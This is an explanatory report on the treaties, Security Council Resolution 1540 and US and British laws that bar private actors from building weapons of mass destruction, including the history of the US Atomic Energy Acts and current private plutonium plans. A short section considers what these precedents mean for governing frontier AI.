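# How nuclear and biological weapons are kept out of private hands, and what the precedents mean for AI

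## Who is forbidden to build what

International law requires every country to forbid private individuals, companies and armed groups to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which treaties and governments group together as weapons of mass destruction. Diplomats call these people and groups non-state actors. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A private contractor that services warheads for its own government is therefore not a non-state actor, but it would be if it did the same work on its own account.

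The ban grew piecemeal over about sixty years and now rests mainly on three treaties, one agency and one Security Council resolution. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) leaves five states with nuclear weapons and commits every other member to do without them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons for all its members but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons for all its members, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. Resolution 1540 obliges every state, whichever treaties it has joined, to keep all three kinds of weapon from non-state actors.

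- **1945:** The United States tests the first nuclear weapon and drops two on Japan.
- **1946:** Congress closes nuclear development in the United States to private parties.
- **1954:** Congress rewrites that law and lets firms run nuclear facilities under licence.
- **1957:** Governments set up the IAEA.
- **1968:** The NPT opens for signature. It enters into force in 1970.
- **1972:** The BWC opens for signature. It enters into force in 1975.
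- **1993:** The CWC opens for signature. It enters into force in 1997.
- **1995:** The NPT's members extend it indefinitely.
- **2004:** The Security Council adopts Resolution 1540.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States could still make and keep them.

### From treaty to police officer

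Treaties mostly put duties on states. In UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every duty falls on a government, so a private person cannot break the treaty. No article requires governments to make it a crime for private people to build nuclear weapons.

The BWC and the CWC do require governments to stop private actors. Under Article IV of the BWC, members must take any national measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on their territory. Article VII of the CWC, reproduced as *National Implementation Measures* on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, is more specific. Each member must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and firms, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do. It must enforce this prohibition through criminal law that also applies to its nationals abroad.

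Resolution 1540 created a general duty of this kind for nuclear weapons. The Security Council used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members at once, to require them to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private manufacture, possession and use. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a briefing from the London policy institute Chatham House, contrasted this approach with the slow pace of treaty-making. It also cautioned that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether its monitoring committee and supporting states could get countries to carry it out.

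Treaties apply to private individuals through national law. A treaty binds a state, and the state passes a statute. A regulator then licenses people and firms with a good reason to handle the technology, and police and prosecutors deal with those who break the rules.

Biological weapons in the United States make a good worked example, partly because the chain took so long to assemble. The Senate approved the BWC in 1974. Congress passed the matching statute, the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990), sixteen years later. Anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon now faces any prison term up to life. Congress also gave investigators ways to step in before an attack:

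- The Attorney General can seek a warrant to seize an agent. In an emergency, officers can seize and destroy it on probable cause alone.
- The government can ask a civil court for an injunction against preparations.
- Investigators can seek a wiretap for this offence.

The same statute protects peaceful research. A vaccine laboratory may hold the same organism that a terrorist wants, so Congress based the rules on purpose and quantity. The government may seize an agent whose type or amount has "no apparent justification" for peaceful use, but the holder can defeat the seizure by showing a peaceful purpose and a reasonable amount.

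Britain's Parliament passed the Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before the BWC was in force, but it did not extend the main offences to British people acting overseas until the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*.

Other countries still have gaps in their laws. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the CWC's inspections, reports each year on which members have laws to carry out the treaty. According to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of the 193 members had reported such a law by the end of July 2025, and 130 of those laws covered the full minimum set of measures, from definitions to penalties. The remaining 27 members had either passed no such law or not reported one, and only 9 of them answered the OPCW's latest request for an update.

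These numbers probably make the situation look better than it is. Governments report on themselves, and the count covers only statutes, so a country can get full marks without training a single customs officer to recognise a listed chemical. All but one of the members have named a National Authority to handle the treaty at home, but the OPCW accepts that in a country with little chemical industry this can be one or two people in a ministry.

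A few states have likewise not reported under Resolution 1540. In April 2004, the Security Council asked for first reports within six months. By March 2026, 185 states had sent one, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent body that follows the Council's work. The other eight UN members were more than twenty-one years late.

### State, firm and person

Three questions about these weapons have different answers: whether a state may have the weapon, whether a firm may work with the technology behind it, and whether a private person may build the weapon. People arguing about who may have these weapons often treat the three as one question.

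| | May a state have the weapon? | May a firm work with the technology? | May a private person build the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Five may under the NPT; its other members may not | Yes, with a licence | No |
| Biological | No BWC member may | Yes, for peaceful purposes | No |
| Chemical | No CWC member may | Yes, for peaceful purposes, subject to reporting and inspection | No |

India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, but they never joined the NPT, so its ban does not bind them.

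States that have nuclear weapons can forbid their own people to have them, and in practice they do. In Britain, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, a person who develops, produces or possesses a nuclear weapon without the Secretary of State's authorisation faces life imprisonment under the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*. The offence also covers nuclear explosives that were never meant as weapons, such as those made for civil engineering.

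Section 2122 of the US Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* makes it unlawful for "any person, inside or outside of the United States" to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon, except in the government's own programme. The Attorney General leads investigations of this offence. Section 2131 instead allows nuclear facilities to be owned or run, but only with a licence. The US Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) chapter defines its offence in terms similar to the atomic weapons ban and also applies to "any person".

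*Information About the Convention*, published by NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says that governments must ensure toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes, and that chemical firms' plants are subject to national reporting rules and OPCW inspection if they make chemicals on the treaty's lists.

### Why uranium is easier to watch than a microbe

All nuclear weapons need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The most common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* by Friess, Kütt and colleagues. *Fissile Materials Basics*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that uranium must be mined, processed and enriched, and that plutonium is made by irradiating uranium in a reactor. Both require large industrial plants, which governments build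 and other governments notice. A private group would therefore have to get its material from someone who already had it.

The world has a lot of fissile material, but a limited number of known owners hold it and can count it, which helps with control. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) put the total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of plutonium. Going by the breakdown in the same panel's *Fissile material stocks*, a little over two thirds of the total is in weapons or available for them.

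The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but each state is responsible for protecting its own material from theft. The Union of Concerned Scientists stresses that the IAEA has no legal authority over this protection, although it helps when a government asks.

Pathogens, the microbes and viruses that cause disease, fit this model badly because they occur in nature, they grow, and many ordinary institutions have lawful reasons to keep them. Tucker (2003), in *Biosecurity*, a study of laboratory security by a former UN weapons inspector, saw security risks at roughly a third of the world's 1,500 culture collections, which store and sell microbe samples for research. Tucker also repeats an account of scientists at the US Army's leading biodefence laboratory who, when required to account for their hazardous stocks, photocopied an old inventory and changed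 the date. Better bookkeeping would help only so far, because a living culture grows and has no fixed total that would reveal a loss, the way an owner's plutonium total reveals a missing kilogram.

The weapons also differ in the resources an attacker needs. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy argued that a nuclear bomb, or a chemical arsenal large enough for mass casualties, requires a large industrial base and most likely the means of a state, while terrorists could start an epidemic with far fewer resources if they managed to obtain and deliver a contagious, lethal pathogen. This assumes they can do both, and the two American attacks that Tucker describes fell well short of an epidemic. In 1984 a cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five.

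### Where a government can act

A government that wants to stop someone from building a weapon can act at several points on the way.

- **The deed.** Criminal law forbids making, having or using the weapon, and usually also attempting it or helping someone else.
- **The material.** Owners count it and guard it, and regulators decide who may hold it.
- **The equipment.** Regulators license the plants at home. Export controls, which are licensing rules on sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, cover the rest.
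- **The knowledge.** Governments classify some information and restrict who may share it.
- **Detection and punishment.** Inspectors, customs officers, police and courts find breaches and make them costly.

Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to act at nearly all of these points. They must ban non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons, account for and protect materials, police their borders, control exports and penalise violations. The resolution covers knowledge indirectly, by including "technology" in its definition of related materials.

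The mix of controls varies with the weapon. Nuclear control relies heavily on restricting access to nuclear material, while chemical control relies on inspecting industry. Neither approach works as well for biological weapons, so their control depends heavily on criminal law and on rules about who may enter laboratories.

### Where AI comes in

The comparison with AI uses three terms. Compute is the computing power used to train and run an AI model, often measured in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies train most of these models, and no treaty forbids a state, firm or person from training them.

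People compare AI with weapons of mass destruction partly because they fear harm on a similar scale, and partly because frontier training seems to have a bottleneck like the nuclear one. It takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that can be counted. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) argues that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If AI is dangerous but widely accessible, Vermeer points to the governance of genetic engineering instead.

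Frontier AI may well meet both descriptions at different stages. Training a model requires chips, but the finished weights are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. In that respect, weights are more like a microbial culture than plutonium.

A second difficulty is that weapons law forbids private individuals to build the weapon but allows firms to work with the technology under certain conditions. A ban on private frontier AI would forbid firms to work with the technology at all. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this for nuclear energy, but the treaties did not, and anyone who cites them in support of a ban would need to show that a general-purpose model is more like a warhead than a reactor.

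## The United States ban on private nuclear development

From August 1946 to August 1954, American law allowed almost no private nuclear industry. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the Act's opening findings, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet predict how civilian atomic energy would affect society or the economy, and it expected to revise the law "from time to time".

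Congress wanted atomic energy to raise living standards and strengthen "free competition in private enterprise", but it put defence and security first. It therefore let private people do research, with government money if they needed it, but gave production, material and weapons to a new Atomic Energy Commission. The President appointed the Commission's five members with the Senate's consent.

Strictly speaking, the Act barred everyone except the Commission, because Congress defined "person" to include universities, foreign governments and every other US government agency. The armed forces could make atomic weapons only if the President directed the Commission to authorise it.

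### What the Commission controlled

Under Section 4, only the Commission could own plants that produced fissile material, apart from some research plants. (The 1946 Act calls the material "fissionable", and later American law calls it "special nuclear material".) Private contractors could operate the Commission's plants if they reported as required, accepted frequent inspection, followed the security rules and hired subcontractors only with permission. Firms needed a licence to make or sell equipment for producing fissile material, including specially designed parts.

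Under section 5, the Commission was also the sole owner of fissile material, whoever had made it. It compensated anyone who already held some and could let them keep it on loan. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to hold or transfer the material without the Commission's authority, to import or export it, or to take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad. The rules for uranium ore were looser, presumably because Congress wanted people to find more. Miners needed a licence to transfer ore after mining it, but the Commission could not require reports on small quantities if the paperwork would discourage prospecting.

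Section 6 banned anyone from manufacturing, producing, transferring or acquiring an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. The Commission could make bombs only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Research on weapons remained legal, although the Act's secrecy rules limited what researchers could disclose.

Section 7 covered all other uses of atomic energy. A firm needed a licence from the Commission to build or run any device that used fissile material. When a civilian use became practical, the Commission had to write a report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of that use. The President sent the report to Congress with recommendations, and the Commission could not issue the first licence until Congress had then been in session for ninety days. The Commission had to refuse a licence, or attach conditions, if the licensee's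 business might foster a monopoly.

A further rule in section 7 prevented this procedure from leading to private nuclear power. Outside the research exemptions, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material as a by-product. Uranium reactors produce plutonium, which is fissile, so on the wording of the Act a company could not have obtained a licence for a commercial uranium reactor even if Congress had welcomed the report.

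Wilfully building a bomb carried the same maximum penalty as wilfully owning an unauthorised production plant, five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum prison term rose to twenty years for anyone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death or life imprisonment. The Commission could also ask a court to stop a person who was about to break the law.

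### The bomb-quantity threshold

Congress applied the same test to plants and to material: could the holder end up with enough for a bomb?

A plant was exempt from state ownership only if it was useful for research and could not, in the Commission's opinion, make enough fissile material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The owner of a large plant would not have gained an exemption by calling it a laboratory or running it slowly, because the test was based on how much the plant could produce.

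The Commission could give fissile material to researchers, doctors and licensees, but only in quantities and on terms that kept any applicant from getting enough for a weapon. It had to take material back from anyone who used it for a purpose not stated in their application.

Neither rule sets a limit in kilograms, so the Commission could adjust the limit as knowledge changed without going back to Congress. It also meant a laboratory could not tell from the Act alone whether its plant was small enough.

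The rule on material had a more serious weakness. It limited each applicant separately, so several applicants could each have held a permitted amount and pooled it. The Commission could set the terms of each loan, had to refuse anyone whose possession of material it judged harmful to national security, and had to frequently inspect research plants that produced fissile material. But these safeguards could prevent pooling only if the Commission noticed that applicants who looked unrelated on paper were connected.

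### Research stayed private and got public money

Congress required the government to support private research. Section 3 directed the Commission to ensure that private and public institutions continued research on nuclear processes, energy production, and medical, industrial and military uses, and to support them with contracts and loans. Section 5 required it to distribute, as far as practicable, enough fissile material for "widespread independent research".

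Researchers were also exempt from most of the licensing rules. Congress defined research and development broadly enough to include building and testing experimental devices, so the text, read literally, allowed a university to build a small experimental reactor without a licence under section 7. The university would still have needed to get the fuel from the Commission.

The freedom had limits. The Commission could require reports from private laboratories and inspect their work. Its research contracts could not stop scientists from publishing except where the law required secrecy. That exception was large because of the rules on Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists.

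### How Congress opened the industry

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress allowed firms to own and run reactors under licence, and even plants that produced fissile material. The 1946 Act's ban on private industry had lasted only eight years, which is a caution for anyone who wants to copy that Act for AI.

Congress gave its reasons in the text. The declaration of policy now opened by stating that atomic energy has peaceful as well as military uses. The aim of research changed from "maximum scientific progress" in 1946 to "scientific and industrial progress" in 1954. Congress also wanted "widespread participation" in peaceful uses, as far as security and public safety allowed, and wanted to share the benefits with cooperating nations.

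Licensing became much easier for firms. The Commission only had to find in writing that a type of facility was of practical value, a requirement that replaced the report to Congress and ninety-day wait. A commercial licence could run for up to forty years and was renewable. The Commission could not give one to a company it had reason to believe was under foreign control, or to anyone whose activities it thought would endanger security or public health. In cases of extreme importance, it could take back a licensee's nuclear material, or enter the plant and run it, before going through the usual procedures.

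The 1954 Act was stricter than the 1946 Act in one respect. It created a separate licensing scheme for research reactors, whereas the 1946 Act had exempted research from the licence for using atomic energy.

Congress kept the bomb-quantity threshold for unlicensed research plants but reworded the rule on material. That rule had barred applicants from obtaining enough for a bomb, and it now required the Commission to distribute material on terms that would not permit any user "to construct an atomic weapon". The change moved the emphasis from how much material a firm held to what it could do with it, which probably suited a power industry that would need material in bulk.

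Firms still could not own their fuel. Congress found in 1954 that government ownership of all special nuclear material was "essential to the common defense and security". It deleted that finding in the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (1964), which let licensed firms own the material.

Power companies soon had to own their nuclear fuel. After 1970 the Commission could supply their reactors only by selling them fuel, and the companies had to end existing leases by the middle of 1973. To ease the change, Congress guaranteed a government price for plutonium from licensed reactors until the end of 1970. From 1969 the Commission could enrich customers' own uranium in its plants for a fee.

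In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Johnson said that compulsory state ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and pointed to the progress in nuclear power since 1954. He said the new law would meet the wishes of private enterprise and the government would keep the control it needed.

The point about control seems right to me in substance, but it needs an argument that Johnson did not supply.

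Protection against theft depends on guards, licensing and inspections, not on who owns the material, and Congress kept all the Commission's powers to regulate. The government lost its automatic right to the material as owner, but Congress let the Commission requisition it and pay compensation.

| What a private firm could do | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an atomic weapon on its own account | No | No | No |
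| Own a plant that produces fissile material | Only a small research plant | With a licence | With a licence |
| Run a commercial uranium reactor | No | With a licence | With a licence |
| Own fissile material | No | No | With a licence |

Congress changed the rules in every row of the table except the first. It had put weapons and industry in separate sections of the law from the start, so it could open the industry to private companies without changing the section on weapons.

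Britain achieved much the same result with looser rules. Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946 let a minister forbid people to hold nuclear materials or run atomic plants without a licence, but it did not make the state the owner of all fissile material. A 1959 law set up site licences for reactors outside the state's own atomic authority. Private bomb-building became punishable by life in prison only in 2001, long after Britain had a civilian nuclear industry.

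### The law today

The American weapons ban is now section 2122 of Title 42 of the US Code, and it has become broader while the other restrictions have been loosened. The 1946 offence covered making, transferring and acquiring a weapon. Congress added possession, import and export in 1954. In December 2004 it added receiving a weapon, using one, and possessing one while threatening to use it. It also extended the ban to acts outside the United States and to anyone who takes part in developing a weapon.

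In 1946, Congress expressly kept weapons research lawful. The ban now covers "development", which closes most of that gap. A private team that knowingly worked on a bomb could break the law long before it had anything to assemble. In 2004, Congress narrowed the offence in one way, by requiring that the person act knowingly.

American authorities can prosecute an offence, wherever it happens, only if it has a link to the United States. For example, the offence may affect interstate or foreign commerce, an American may commit it abroad, the victim may be an American abroad, or the target may be US government property. The law also covers anyone who helps or conspires with such an offender.

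Section 2272 sets the penalties for the weapons offence. They cannot be inferred from the five-year maximum prison term that Congress set in 1946 and repeated in 1954. The only penalty in section 2122 itself is a fine of up to $1,000, which Congress added in 2023 for people who deliberately obstruct a government vehicle carrying weapons or nuclear material.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, issues the facility licences that section 2131 requires.

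Which of the two sections applies to a device depends on its purpose. In the 1954 Act, Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon, or the development or testing of one. A nuclear explosive for digging a canal might therefore fall outside the American weapons ban, though not the British one. Its builder would still need a license, because the licensing rules also cover other devices that use significant amounts of nuclear material.

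### Private enrichment and plutonium since 2025

Under the 1946 Act, only the Commission could have owned a commercial enrichment plant. The NRC has now licensed a private company, Global Laser Enrichment, to build and run one in Paducah, Kentucky, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). It is the first new commercial enrichment plant the NRC has authorised in more than a decade. The plant would recover usable uranium from old government stockpiles and enrich some of it to at most 8% uranium-235 for reactor fuel. The company has not yet made a final decision to invest.

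Other firms also want to build enrichment plants. In September 2026, General Matter submitted an application of more than 1,000 pages to build another plant in Paducah (World Nuclear News, *General Matter submits licence application for enrichment plant*, 2026). The French-owned company Orano wants to build a centrifuge plant in Tennessee. The Department of Energy has put billions of dollars into private enrichment projects, partly to reduce dependence on imports.

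Objections to the laser plant have mostly been local. Focal News' *Federal Regulators Approve First New U.S. Uranium Enrichment Plant in 15 Years* (2026) mentions concerns about transparency and the environment. The plutonium plan has caused more alarm, perhaps partly because the laser plant's fuel has low enrichment. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security non-profit, says in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) that ordinary reactor fuel, at around 5% uranium-235, would be enormously difficult to turn into a weapon.

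The plutonium plan goes further than anything Congress debated in 1964, when the private plutonium in question came out of civilian reactors.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying most of its surplus plutonium, which comes from the weapons programme, and to make it available for fuel. By June 2026 the department was negotiating with five companies over nearly 20 tonnes: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear (Department of Energy, 2026). The New York Times reported that a final deal would be the first to make American weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies (quoted in nuclear-news, *Nuclear Startups Are in "Advanced Negotiations" to Buy Cold War Plutonium*, 2026).

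The department's case is partly financial. It regards the plutonium as a multi-billion-dollar burden that could become fuel, and the companies would pay for the processing plants, from design to decommissioning. Each company must also submit detailed plans for safety, security and safeguards.

Critics doubt both the economics and the security. Kovac notes that no operating American reactor is built to run on plutonium fuel. Roecker pointed out that France subsidises its programme and that Japan has spent billions on one that has yet to start. He also said that getting enough material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that the United States has spent decades removing such material from countries that did not need it. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear power plant systems at New York University, was not convinced that start-ups could store plutonium properly.

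Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected more to the regulator than to the firms. He said the plan would be less worrying if the federal government could be trusted to impose the right standards (Financial Times, cited in Wilkins, 2025, *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*). The department promises "strict independent oversight", but its announcement does not name the overseer, and the department would authorise the processing plants itself.

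The new orders may also face a legal challenge. In September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a public environmental review on behalf of two watchdog groups and a person who lives near the Savannah River nuclear site. In its letter, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), the Law Project argues that the orders change the disposal programme so much that federal law requires such a review.

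If the five companies shared the plutonium equally, each would get about four tonnes, far more than the 1946 Act let any applicant hold. Under the 1954 wording, which Congress kept when it allowed private ownership, the test is instead whether the terms of supply would stop the holder from building a weapon. Plutonium from the weapons programme is much easier to make into a weapon than ordinary reactor fuel, so preventing this would depend almost entirely on those terms.

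## How international law reaches individuals

No international court tries private people for building weapons of mass destruction, so international law depends on each country to pass a ban like the American one and enforce it.

A treaty usually cannot replace that national law. In Britain and many other countries, courts cannot apply a treaty directly until the legislature enacts it. Some countries let judges apply treaties directly, but weapons treaties set no prison terms, and most legal systems do not let a court impose a punishment that no law provides. The legislature therefore has to define the offence, set the penalty and establish jurisdiction, the courts' authority to hear a case. Jurisdiction may cover only acts on the country's own soil, or it may extend to its citizens' acts abroad or to any suspect its police find.

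### What the treaties ask of legislatures

Article IV of the BWC requires governments to prevent biological weapons on their territory and anywhere else under their jurisdiction or control. It does not mention criminal law, penalties or citizens abroad, and leaves most of these choices to them. Article VII of the CWC, drafted twenty years later, requires members to have criminal laws that cover their nationals abroad. It also requires them to give each other legal assistance, which matters when the suspect is in one country and the evidence is in another.

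Two nuclear conventions are more specific about crimes and suspects. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, originally protected mainly civilian material in international transport. Its members must make it a crime to steal nuclear material, obtain it by fraud or demand it with threats. They must also punish anyone who handles it without authority in a way likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. An amendment agreed in 2005 extended this protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use or storage, and added smuggling and sabotage to the crimes. The amendment did not take effect until 2016, and binds only the countries that have ratified it.

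The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, also from 2005, comes closer to a ban on private bomb-building. A person commits an offence by making or possessing a nuclear explosive, or a device that spreads radioactive material, with intent to kill, seriously injure or do substantial damage. Possessing radioactive material with the same intent is also an offence, as are attempts and complicity. The convention does not cover someone who builds a nuclear explosive without such intent. It also generally does not apply when the suspect and victims are all citizens of the country where the crime took place and the suspect is still there.

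Members of either convention must give their courts jurisdiction over offences committed on their territory, on ships and aircraft registered with them, and by their own nationals anywhere. If a foreigner suspected of an offence elsewhere is found on their territory, they must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to their own prosecutors. This duty, known as the duty to extradite or prosecute, does not guarantee a trial, because the prosecutors may decide that the evidence is too weak.

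### Resolution 1540, paragraph by paragraph

The main duties in Security Council Resolution 1540 are in its first three paragraphs, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints in full.

**Paragraph 1** bars governments from giving any form of support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

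**Paragraph 2** requires laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of those things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" makes terrorism the main concern but not a condition. The paragraph therefore covers someone who builds a bomb without intending harm, whom the nuclear terrorism convention does not cover. It does not set a minimum sentence, require a country to apply the laws to its citizens abroad, or require it to extradite or prosecute anyone.

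**Paragraph 3** requires controls on the things a weapon-builder would need. States must:

- account for and secure sensitive items in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- use border controls and policing against smugglers and brokers;
- control exports, including transit, re-export, financing and the identity of the end user, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

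The Council used softer language for much of the rest. It "calls upon" states to send a first report and, when necessary, to draw up lists of controlled goods. This wording makes reporting closer to a firm request than an obligation, although Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by a disarmament group, describes it as an obligation. The eight states that have never reported are therefore in a stronger legal position than a state that has never passed a law.

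| | Must national law be criminal law? | Must it cover citizens abroad? | Is there a duty to extradite or prosecute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| CWC | Yes | Yes | No, but members owe each other legal assistance |
| Physical protection convention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resolution 1540 | Not specified for the weapons ban; criminal or civil penalties for export violations | Not specified | No |

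### Why the resolution binds countries outside the treaties

Countries choose whether to join a weapons treaty, but all members of the United Nations have agreed, under Article 25 of its Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council order measures once it has found a threat to international peace. In Resolution 1540 the Council made that finding in the opening line, invoked Chapter VII, and began each of the three main paragraphs with "Decides".

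India, Israel and Pakistan must therefore outlaw private nuclear weapons even though they never joined the NPT. The BWC had gaps in its membership too. Lentzos's *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* reports that in 2022 the treaty had 185 members, while four states had signed but not ratified it and nine had neither signed nor ratified it.

Joining the NPT would not have closed the nuclear gap either, because that treaty does not require members to pass criminal laws. In 2004 the physical protection convention dealt with the theft and misuse of nuclear material, and the nuclear terrorism convention did not yet exist. The resolution is still the only universal, binding instrument that requires states to keep all three kinds of weapon from non-state actors, as the British diplomat MacNaughtan told the Council in March 2026 (*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international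 security today*).

### The objection that the Council was legislating

President George W. Bush proposed the resolution to the UN General Assembly in 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will, the Security Council's five permanent members then discussed an American draft for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members. More than a third of UN members spoke at a public debate on 22 April 2004, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously six days later.

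Some governments thought the Council had gone beyond its job. Its measures normally address a particular crisis, such as an invasion. In this case, fifteen states had written a general rule for every country, with no end date, and five of the fifteen could veto any change to it. Indonesia still objected to this legislative role in a 2007 debate. Cuba complained that the resolution was deliberately ambiguous and might let states undermine the UN Charter and existing treaties.

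The legal reply is fairly strong. The Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace, and does not limit it to threats from a particular country. The Council had already ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism in 2001. Resolution 1540 left each legislature to write its own law under "national procedures", and paragraph 5 preserves the rights and duties of members of the NPT, BWC and CWC.

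That reply is a weaker answer to the complaint about fairness. Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa argued that the focus on proliferation was drawing attention away from disarmament, and that only eliminating these weapons would remove the danger. The Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and the resolution does not require them to give up any. The resentment matters in practice because the Council can order a country to pass a law but needs that country's legislature, customs service and police to make the law work.

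### How far states have carried it out

The Council created a committee of all fifteen members to monitor the resolution, at first for two years. It has renewed the committee's mandate several times, most recently until the end of November 2032. Nine experts are supposed to assist the committee.

The committee completed its latest comprehensive review in 2022, according to a briefing its chair gave to the United Nations Security Council in March 2023. The review found significant progress, but the chair still described full implementation as a "long-term task" in the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). When the Council renewed the committee's mandate in November 2022, it recognised that many states still needed help.

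The chair's 2025 figures mostly measure paperwork:

- 156 states had named an official as a point of contact.
- 39 had submitted voluntary action plans, 48 plans in all.
- 46 states and 20 international or regional organisations had offered assistance, but the committee received only five new requests for it that year.

The last figure could mean that most countries no longer need help, or that the governments most in need have too few officials to prepare a request. Several states told the Council in 2007 that even reporting was hard for small countries, and New Zealand made a similar point about capacity on behalf of the Pacific islands.

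Export controls are harder for states to implement than reporting requirements, because they need a law, a licensing office and trained customs staff. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had enacted national export-control legislation by early 2026, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026). The 1540 Committee approved its first technical guide to export controls in 2025, twenty-one years after the Council made the controls compulsory.

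### A committee without a chair

The committee works by consensus, so one member can block much of its work. It had not agreed a programme of work for 2025 when the Council met that August. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* summarises the meeting. The United States blamed China, accusing it of spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. It also accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from training events and from a forum on national implementation of the BWC. China rejected the charge against it. Russia argued that the committee had no mandate for control and oversight, and that governments should not use the resolution as a pretext to interfere in other states' affairs.

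Members agreed a programme for 2026, but by March the committee had only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report. It also had no chair, so the United States, which held the Council's monthly presidency, had to present the annual briefing.

The vacancy stemmed mainly from a dispute over the committee on Iran sanctions, rather than from Resolution 1540, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Council members allocate the chairs of all their committees as a package, so a dispute over one can delay the rest. Britain, France and the United States hold that the Council's old sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025 through the "snapback" procedure linked to the 2015 nuclear deal. China and Russia say the sanctions ended for good that October, and they refuse to recognise the committee. Colombia suggested appointing the Iran committee's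 chair separately. The three Western powers would accept this, but China and Russia were apparently uncomfortable because the plan required the disputed committee to meet.

The Security Council did not allocate the 2025 chairs of its subsidiary bodies until 29 May that year. By 19 August 2026, it still had not allocated the 2026 chairs. Its ten elected members and five incoming members called this the longest delay in the Council's history in a statement published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of sanctions on Iran (*Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). Russia's ambassador blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider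 sanctions that Moscow regards as outdated.

National laws stay in force even when the committee has no chair. The greater risk is to the help that countries need to write and enforce those laws, and to the next comprehensive review, due by December 2027. The Council's monthly presidents have filled in for the missing chairs but have done only selected, urgent work, because they have their own duties and some members apparently fear that carrying on as normal would ease the pressure for a deal.

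### One order, three countries

Suppose a buyer in country A orders specialised parts from a firm in country B. The firm ships them to country C, where the buyer's partners intend to build a nuclear weapon. All three countries belong to the United Nations, so Resolution 1540 applies to each.

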